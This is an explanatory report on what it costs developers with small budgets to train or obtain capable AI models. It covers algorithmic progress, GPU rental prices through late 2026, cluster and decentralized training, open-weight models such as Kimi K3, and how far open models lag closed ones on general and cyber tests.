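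The wait is longer if the million dollars must also cover experiments. Z.ai spent about an eighth of its R&D compute budget on final runs. A developer that did the same would have only $125,000 for the final run and, with methods improving 4.2-fold a year, would wait 4.7 years. The wait is shorter if the developer's budget grows. If it put the full million into the final run and doubled that spending every year, it would reach the ability in 2.2 years, as if methods were improving 8.4-fold a year.

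A developer with a fixed budget can train a better model every year and still fall further behind the leader. With the same growth rates, a $1 million budget today buys what the leader could train about two years ago. After 3.2 years, it buys what the leader can train today, so the lag has grown to 3.2 years. The lag grows by about four and a half months each year because both developers benefit from the same improvements, but only the leader also increases its investment.

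### GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is one of the few models for which such a calculation can be checked against actual training runs. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has repeatedly tried to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. He estimates that the original training used 32 Google chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000.

In January 2026, Karpathy's open-source project nanochat took 3.04 hours on a single machine with eight H100s to train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. At about $24 an hour for the machine, the training cost $73 (*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*). Karpathy concluded that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison 2026).

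| Year | Training time | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI | 168 hours | $256 | $43,000 |
| 2024, Karpathy's llm.c | 24 hours | $28 | $672 |
| October 2025, nanochat | 12 hours | $24 | $288 |
| January 2026, nanochat | 3.04 hours | $24 | $73 |

The second row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the third from Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. Cheaper and faster machines explain much of the fall in cost up to 2024. After that, the hardware stayed the same and its hourly price barely changed, but the training time fell to an eighth. The comparison is a little loose, because llm.c reproduced GPT-2 itself, while nanochat can use any model that beats GPT-2's score. Nanochat's training time has since fallen further, to 2.76 hours on the leaderboard that Mintlify hosts with the project's documentation.

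If the cost had fallen 4.2-fold a year, the $43,000 model would have cost about $2 by January 2026. Gundlach and colleagues' finding about scale would help explain the slower fall, since GPT-2 is very small by current standards. Another likely reason is that few people had much to gain from making a 2019 model cheaper. The sudden progress once Karpathy took an interest supports this, with training time falling by three-quarters between October 2025 and January 2026, much faster than any estimate of the general trend.

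Higher GPU rents can undo part of such a gain. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour that Nebius charges from October 2026, the three-hour run would cost $109, which is still almost 400 times cheaper than the original. Nanochat's documentation compares the model with a child in kindergarten, and almost nobody would pay for that ability now, though GPT-2 was once close to the frontier.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

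In the calculations so far, the leader stays ahead in computing power forever. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will eventually stop mattering. By a "meek" model they mean one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law for prediction error (the "loss"):

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra operations. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because human text is partly unpredictable. Both developers start with $1,000. Each year, better chips multiply their effective compute by 1.4 and better methods multiply it by 2.8, but the leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57. The leader's advantage is the difference between the two losses.

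| Years after an equal start | Cost of the leader's run | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 |

The advantage grows for 3.3 years, then shrinks towards zero even though the gap in spending keeps widening. This happens because each developer is approaching the same floor, and the leader gets close to it sooner. The last row cannot happen, because the training run would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. This doesn't weaken the argument, since the small developer catches up more easily if the leader has to stop scaling. When Gundlach and colleagues assumed that growth in investment ends after five years, the result hardly changed.

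The timing is much less certain than the direction. By this formula, a developer with a fixed budget of $100 million would fall further behind for about 3.6 years if a rival started level today and raised its spending 2.4-fold a year. With an older estimate of the scaling law's exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would widen for almost ten years. That would cover most of the decisions governments now have to make about AI.

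It is also unclear how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. At a difference of 0.20 it would need about 13 tokens, and at 0.01 about 220. They take the growing number as evidence of convergence. But 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so even after twenty years an ideal observer could easily tell the models apart, though a human reader would need far more text.

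Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among commercial models offered to users in a fixed, low price range, the best scores approached those of the best models overall. When they instead grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap with the best models appeared constant or growing. The price comparison is based on what users pay to run models, some of which were very expensive to train, so it provides little evidence about what a small developer can train for itself.

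Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies most clearly to models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let a model acquire skills that the text does not contain, so there may be no common floor to approach. Models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in ability. For example, only a few tokens in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

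### Rising investment, secret methods and abilities without a ceiling

Whether developers with small budgets catch up depends largely on how one measures ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, calls a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes and "mighty" if it does not. The paper proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more computing power never lowers the score. Both developers approach the limit, so the gap between their scores shrinks to zero.

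The gap between leader and follower persists on almost every measure of ability that has no upper limit. Suppose ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, so that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's fourfold, the gap in ability widens by the same amount every year. The gap would vanish only if ability grew more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which itself hardly grows.

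The gap between two models can be small on one measure and large on another. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. On a test of single steps, they are less than one percentage point apart. On a long task that any mistake ruins, the weaker model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps and the stronger one about 693. An engineer who checks the work after every step would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave the model alone for a week would pay a great deal for it. Accuracy at this level is also expensive, because under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

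An ability can keep improving after further gains stop being useful, as has happened in chess. The strongest programs are still getting better against one another, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A larger computer therefore helps only in games against other programs, such as in a computer chess tournament.

Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to keep its advantage in contests where the reward goes to whoever is slightly better, such as algorithmic trading, litigation and the competition for an audience's attention. Even where performance reaches a ceiling, an early leader may keep its customers because they have built their work around its products.

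Rising investment matters most for abilities that have no upper limit. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, and that increase was enough by itself to explain the whole improvement. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computing power. A developer that is behind, with excellent methods and a small budget, can therefore build an unusually good small model but probably cannot take the lead.

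Secret methods weaken the access effect more directly. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When leading companies keep their discoveries secret, the threefold annual gain is no longer available to everyone, and followers have to wait for leaks, departing employees or someone else to make the same discovery. Fogelson and colleagues reply that secrecy only delays convergence on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress is still shared. Convergence would eventually happen under those conditions, but the delay could be long. If shared methods improved by only 1.5 times a year instead of 3, the developer with $1 million would wait 6.2 years for the $100 million ability instead of 3.2.

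Many dangerous abilities only require a model to reach a certain level of capability, so a fixed budget will eventually be enough to obtain them. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of running an automated phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. They add that other aspects of misuse, such as the number of targets attacked, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to defenders, may have no ceiling or may depend on the opponent.

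## Renting the machines, and how many can be rented

A small developer who waits for better methods still needs machines to run them on. The calculations so far mostly assumed that the price of a GPU-hour would stay constant or fall, in line with the first premise of the argument that powerful AI will spread. Rents fell for more than two years, but then they rose again. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from about $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers of computing power and arranges some rentals itself. A low hourly price also doesn't much help a developer who needs tens of thousands of connected chips and can't find them.

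### The price of an H100-hour since 2023

Cloud providers sell an hour of chip time in several ways. An on-demand customer pays a posted rate and can start and stop at will. A spot customer pays a fluctuating rate for spare capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. Brokers also use "spot" for any short-term deal. A contract customer commits to a number of chips for months or years at a privately negotiated price. SemiAnalysis reports that contracts account for most of the market by value, so the prices on providers' websites apply to less than half of it.

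| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

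These H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of observed prices, and the $1.70 and $2.35 above are the midpoints of two of these ranges. The composite index averages prices from many providers and gives the large cloud companies more weight than the neoclouds.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell 44%, from about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70. H100 rents had started at about $4.70 and passed $8 at the height of the 2023 rush, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. The drop from that peak to $1.70 is nearly fivefold, but much of it comes from comparing a short-term price with a contract price.

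Posted prices showed almost no sign of the coming shortage. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year contracts rose 38% while the composite index fell four cents. On-demand prices stayed between $2.20 and $3.00 through January, and in February nothing was left to rent. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices once they set them, so when demand rises, the machines fill up before the price changes.

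By March 2026, one-year H100 contracts were back at their spring 2024 price, which few people in the industry had expected. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", meaning the generation that includes the H100 and H200. SemiAnalysis, which quoted him, also expected rents to keep falling, because about a hundred GPU clouds were competing for mostly the same customers.

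### Rents since April 2026

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. The spot rent for the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to data from Ornn, which brokers short-term rentals and publishes a price index (Tunguz, 2026). In the autumn, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used Ornn's data to calculate that rents had risen since January by 120% for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable.

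The a16z analysis also found that rents were 9% to 143% higher than a depreciation schedule would predict, which is not the same as a rise since January. The schedule assumes that a chip loses a sixth of its original value every year for six years, so a chip that rented for $4 when new would rent for $2 after three years. If it actually rented for $2.80, its rent would be 40% above the schedule but 30% below the original price.

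Different measures of the same chip's rent can also differ by more than the rent changes in a year. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) reports that private B200 deals averaged $3.82 in April, against a listed price of $5.24. Combining figures from different series can even make a rising rent look like a falling one. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* (2026) gives an H100 spot price of $3.12 for January, higher than most later transaction prices, yet Ornn's series rose by a third over the year.

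Measures of rental prices may improve if investors begin to trade on them. Silicon Data, another price-index company, collects rental prices from around 100 sources, and the exchange operator CME plans to list futures tied to Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. Regulators had not approved the futures when Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* appeared, and CME had already missed its target date of 5 October. Until such futures exist, a developer who wants to fix next year's rent has to sign a lease.

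On 28 November, one index put the hourly rent at $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index. The H100 price is well below the launch price of $4.70. One-year contracts in April were also still about a fifth cheaper than in early 2023, though they may have risen since. These prices do not support, for the market as a whole, a claim made in October by Chase Lochmiller, who runs the neocloud Crusoe. He said H100s now earned more than when they first became available in 2023, 고인원 reported for the Korean news agency Newspim.

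At the end of November, many outlets reported that Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which rents out AI data centres and also develops the Grok models, had cut its rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs by up to 35%. The reports trace back to a single note that SemiAnalysis sent to its institutional clients on 25 November. In the note, SemiAnalysis said SpaceX had lowered its price from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relied on another outlet's account of the note, and SpaceX did not respond to her request for comment.

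The cut was much narrower than the headlines implied, because it applied only to short-term offers on small clusters and not to long-term contracts, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Analysts at New Street Research told clients that SpaceX was only bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid. The reduced price was still higher than the index price for a B200 three days later, which was $9.52.

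Musk partly confirmed the report. He said rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in saying his prices are going up, so his admission about small deployments is more credible than his claim about large ones. SemiAnalysis also found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. One month of falling prices after such a steep rise does not show that the shortage is over.

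### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand for running finished models. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use a model repeatedly, and generating images and video also takes a lot of computing power. Rental prices fit this explanation. In late November, the H200 cost 2.3 times as much to rent as the H100. The two chips have the same peak speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory and the H100 has 80. More memory is especially valuable when a large model serves many users at once.

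Someone who only wants to train a model can therefore still get better value from older chips. At the prices of 28 November and 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $24 million on H100s and $34 million on B200s, even though a B200 is more than twice as fast. But people who want to run open-weight models also compete for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that this demand keeps the chips in use for longer than accountants assumed.

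Memory prices also affected the supply of new machines. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were four to five times higher in early 2026 than a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their extra costs, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the investment. Morgan Stanley puts a rack of Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin chips at around $7.8 million, against $4 million for the current GB300 rack, according to Akash Network (2026), a company that runs a marketplace for computing power. A Rubin rack will do more work, so the cost of each calculation won't necessarily double, but an operator has to raise more money before it can rent anything out.

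Chips also need buildings with enough electricity and cooling. SemiAnalysis reports that prices for data-centre space and gas turbines rose during the shortage. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 186,000 H100s would draw roughly 260 megawatts. Nebius expects to sell all the capacity it opens in 2027, according to 고인원's report.

Credit can push rents in either direction. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), which predicts a collapse, reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yield about 18% and that Nvidia has made its commitments to neoclouds conditional on their finding financing. A neocloud that cannot borrow will build less, which keeps chips scarce. But one with large debts and idle machines will accept almost any customer, and a wave of failures could make existing chips very cheap for a while.

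### From a cheap hour to a cluster

Even if rents fell back to $1.70, a developer training a frontier model would still have to find enough chips. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is fifty times the size of the earlier example and close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The table shows what both runs need with H100s at 35% utilisation.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 8 million | 400 million |
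| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,700 | 186,000 |
| Rent at $1.70 per hour | $14 million | $680 million |
| Rent at $2.35 per hour | $19 million | $940 million |
| The same chips on a one-year contract at $2.35 | $76 million | $3.8 billion |
| 25% deposit on that contract | $19 million | $960 million |

Musk says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than roughly 5,000 GPUs, which would be enough for the smaller run, but rising for clusters of the size the larger run needs. If he is right, renting is getting cheaper for developers who want a merely capable model and more expensive for those who want to catch up with the leaders.

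One large block of chips came up for rent in late 2026. According to a SemiAnalysis note, Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at around $5 per chip per hour. Musk disputes that Anthropic is leaving. A tenant who rented the whole block could finish the smaller run in a week for about $40 million. The larger run would take eleven months and cost $2 billion, and by then the leading developers would probably have newer models. Large cloud providers also rent out big clusters, but according to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's H100 clusters go up to 20,000 GPUs. That is about a ninth of the number needed to finish the larger run in 90 days.

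The chips have to be well connected because they exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the weights, since otherwise the copies would drift apart. For a model with 72 billion parameters, these corrections take up 144 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A server with eight H100s typically has network links that carry 3,200 gigabits per second in total, enough to send the corrections in under half a second. A one-gigabit internet connection would need 19 minutes for each of the many thousands of steps in a training run.

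An hour on the same type of chip can be worth very different amounts. Trading Center describes a customer who gets a 10% discount but needs 20% more hours to finish the job, so the bill goes up by 8%. A slow network can easily add that much time to training, but it matters much less for thousands of independent jobs.

Breakdowns also become harder to manage as a cluster grows. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Meta's 16,384 H100s had 419 unplanned stoppages during a 54-day period of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. If stoppages rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 186,000 H100s would stop about every 16 minutes. The developer would have to save its progress constantly, keep spare machines ready and restart very quickly, or utilisation would drop well below the 35% in the table. A tenant that can pay for such a cluster also needs engineers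 who know how to run it.

### Contracts, deposits and the queue

The $940 million figure assumes that a provider will rent out 186,000 chips for just 90 days at the one-year price. SemiAnalysis reports that most large neoclouds want at least a one-year term and prefer two or three. Its contract prices also assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. On a one-year contract, that deposit is roughly the cost of the whole run, since 90 days is about a quarter of a year. The customer can use the remaining nine months for experiments, as MiniMax did with its rented chips, but it has to find the money for a full year before it knows whether its model is good.

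The biggest customers sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, which SemiAnalysis equates to about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the larger run would need around 73,000 of them for 90 days, or about one and a half 100-megawatt clusters. Neoclouds like these contracts because banks will lend against them. Often a large cloud company signs the lease and passes the capacity on to an AI developer, so that the neocloud can borrow using the larger company's credit rating. A new developer without revenue or a guarantor can't give lenders comparable security.

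AI companies with these long leases also compete for the chips that smaller customers would otherwise rent. According to SemiAnalysis, these companies have been renewing their old H100 and H200 leases and taking shorter contracts to supplement their new clusters. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

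Companies that came later had to accept worse terms. Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, learned in June that the rent for its Nvidia B200 chips would rise about 94% when its contracts came up for renewal in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). Buying chips would not have helped much, because delivery of 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months. Mint reports that higher rents have pushed Indian start-ups into three-year commitments.

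A start-up that has committed to renting for three years has to keep paying even if rents collapse. Anthropic has much more freedom. It is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but after early 2027 it can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

Future supply is also concentrated. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* reports that the bank Nomura expects SpaceX alone to receive 20% to 40% of the large Blackwell-type racks that Nvidia ships in 2027. SpaceX rents much of its capacity to others, so some of these machines will still be available to rent. But a few owners will decide who can rent a large cluster and on what terms, even before any government restrictions.

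### Training on scattered machines

A developer who cannot get one large cluster could try to combine many small ones over the internet. The main obstacle is that the clusters must constantly exchange corrections. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps without communicating. The sites then share only the total change in their weights, average these changes, update the common model and begin again. In tests with eight sites and small language models, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the 72-billion-parameter example, a 19-minute transfer every 500 steps adds only about 2.3 seconds per step.

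However, the copies of the model become less alike while they train separately. If the sites wait too long to combine their changes, or if there are too many sites, the average of those changes is less useful and the model learns less from the same amount of computing. The best interval depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connections.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, on three continents. The sites synchronised every 100 steps and compressed the changes they exchanged from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which together cut communication 400-fold. The chips spent 83% to 96% of their time computing. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth as much as the smaller run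 in the table.

The later INTELLECT models are weaker evidence that scattered machines can replace a cluster. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it with reinforcement learning. That kind of training suits scattered machines unusually well, because each machine can generate answers without waiting for the others. For INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 H200s and again started with another developer's model.

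Covenant-72B (2026) is the largest test so far of training from scratch over the internet. Its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join and used a blockchain to record and reward contributions. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

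Suitable hardware meant a server with eight B200s. During training, a model takes up roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machine also has to store corrections and running averages. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.15 terabytes, which fits on eight B200s but not on eight H100s. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 90 B200s at every site, unless the developers also split each copy between sites, which requires far more communication. The participants in a frontier-sized run would therefore be small data centres, and people with gaming computers could contribute very little.

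Training on scattered machines does not obviously save money either. At the H100 price of late November, anyone could have rented the computing power for Covenant-72B from a single provider, 512 chips for a month, for about $1.1 million. The attraction of scattered training is that no single provider can prevent the run or shut it down. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, the organisers would need around 10,000 of these eight-chip servers, even if they lost nothing to slow connections. Each server could earn about $76 an hour from an ordinary customer, so the organisers would have to offer its owner something worth at least as much.

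Epoch AI found in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the computing power used in decentralized projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier training. The largest projects were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, a gap that would close in about five years if both rates continued. Recent progress has been slower. Covenant-72B came about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computing power, which is less than fivefold growth a year and too slow to close the gap.

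The same methods also help the largest companies, which can connect their own data centres with dedicated fibre instead of ordinary internet links. In another 2025 study, Epoch AI concluded that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites across the United States. Ten gigawatts is almost forty times what the 186,000 H100s would need. Companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place have a strong reason to build such networks, and they already own or lease the chips.

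## Getting a capable model without training one from scratch

A group that cannot rent 186,000 H100s, or even 3,700, can still get a capable model if someone else has already trained one. It can download an open-weight model and either run it unchanged or train it further to improve it at a particular job. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. An intelligence service might instead steal the weights of a closed model, which would put it in much the same position as a group that had downloaded an open one.

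### Kimi K3: free weights, expensive machines

In July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its full weights by 27 July. Moonshot concedes on its launch page that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models on sale at the time. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the three in the same order, giving K3 57 on the version of its index then in use, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. On one test, K3 got more questions right than its predecessor, K2.6, but it also made up answers more often, and its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

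Moonshot did not disclose what K3 cost to train. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If K3's run was that large, Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and rental price would put its cost between $24 million and $112 million, excluding experiments. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as Kimi K2 did a year earlier. The claim is believable because it is slightly below the threefold yearly gain that researchers have estimated for the industry.

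Somebody who downloads K3 pays none of that bill. The weights are 4-bit numbers, so the file is about 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. But to answer questions, the model has to be loaded into the fast memory of AI chips. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of it, so K3 would need at least three such servers, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips joined by very fast links.

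K3's design explains the large number of chips. Its network contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. Different tokens use different experts, so a small machine with few users would spend much of its time fetching weights to process a few tokens. An operator who spreads the experts over 64 chips can put 14 on each and process tokens from many users in one batch. The chips then have to pass tokens to one another constantly, which is why they need such fast links.

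At the index price of 28 November, 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips would rent for $694 an hour, or about $6.1 million a year. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens to use the same model over the internet. Leaving aside the smaller charge for input, renting the chips would be cheaper only if the operator generated almost 13,000 tokens per second, day and night. That is enough to serve about 260 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. A large ministry might have that much work for the model, but a small firm almost certainly would not. Artificial Analysis's test tasks cost an average of $0.94 each, so a thousand of them would cost the firm $940.

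Having a model is therefore very different from being able to run it at scale. Replacing a large workforce with K3 would take a great many racks of chips, whereas a hacker may need only a few long sessions. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cost of such sessions in simulated cyberattacks, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

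Paying per use has one serious drawback for a government or company that depends on the model, because the seller can withdraw it. The seller cannot switch off a copy stored on the user's own machines. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026 after an American order restricted access by nationality, because the company could not practically enforce the restriction on a shared cloud service.

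### Training a downloaded model further

An open-weight model's general abilities may not suit a hospital that wants help with its own records or an army that wants a system in its own language. Further training on a few thousand good examples is often enough, and it takes very little computation. Training a model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, on a large set of examples totalling a billion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 35% utilisation and the H100 price of late November, that costs about $450.

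The difficulty is memory. Full training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so K3 would need 45 terabytes, or about 250 B200 chips. A week on that cluster would cost around $400,000 at late November prices, whether or not the chips were busy. Developers often avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. This takes little more memory than running the model, though it may also change the model less.

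Reinforcement learning is more expensive because generating answers takes so much chip time. At the same index prices, a month on 512 H200s, the number Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3, would cost about $2.6 million. That is still a small fraction of MiniMax's annual spending on R&D compute.

Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. AISI notes that anyone who holds the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. There is less reason to think that cheap further training can add a broad ability that the original model lacks. A group that takes this route will usually get a specialised version of someone else's model, and its general ability will depend on which models are available to download.

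### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models are behind closed ones as a lag, the time between the first model with an ability and the first open-weight model with it. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates.

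"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and treated the open model as having caught up if it beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but lower than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. On the stricter standard, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. On the generous standard, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because each score is uncertain by several points.

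AISI tested only cyber abilities, using its own tests. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also placed the models in simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results.

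Others have measured the lag on different tests. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) made a similar comparison using the Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results from an index of cybersecurity tests and a visual reasoning test based on photographs of furniture assembly.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
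|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | best on each day | varies | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
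| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | frontier at that earlier date | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test, September 2026 | open models generally | frontier at that earlier date | about 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the simulated network than one might expect from the table. It did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even then. AISI treats results from these simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has only a few of them and cannot always tell why a model gets stuck.

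It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had earlier found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. Epoch's general figure rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four. Both changes are small compared with the differences between tests.

A four-month lag measures how long ago the leaders had what open models have today, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model that was 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

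Index scores may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so the best released models may not be the best that exist. An average can also hide weakness on the hardest tasks. K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on a general index, but it was far behind the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, The Decoder reported.

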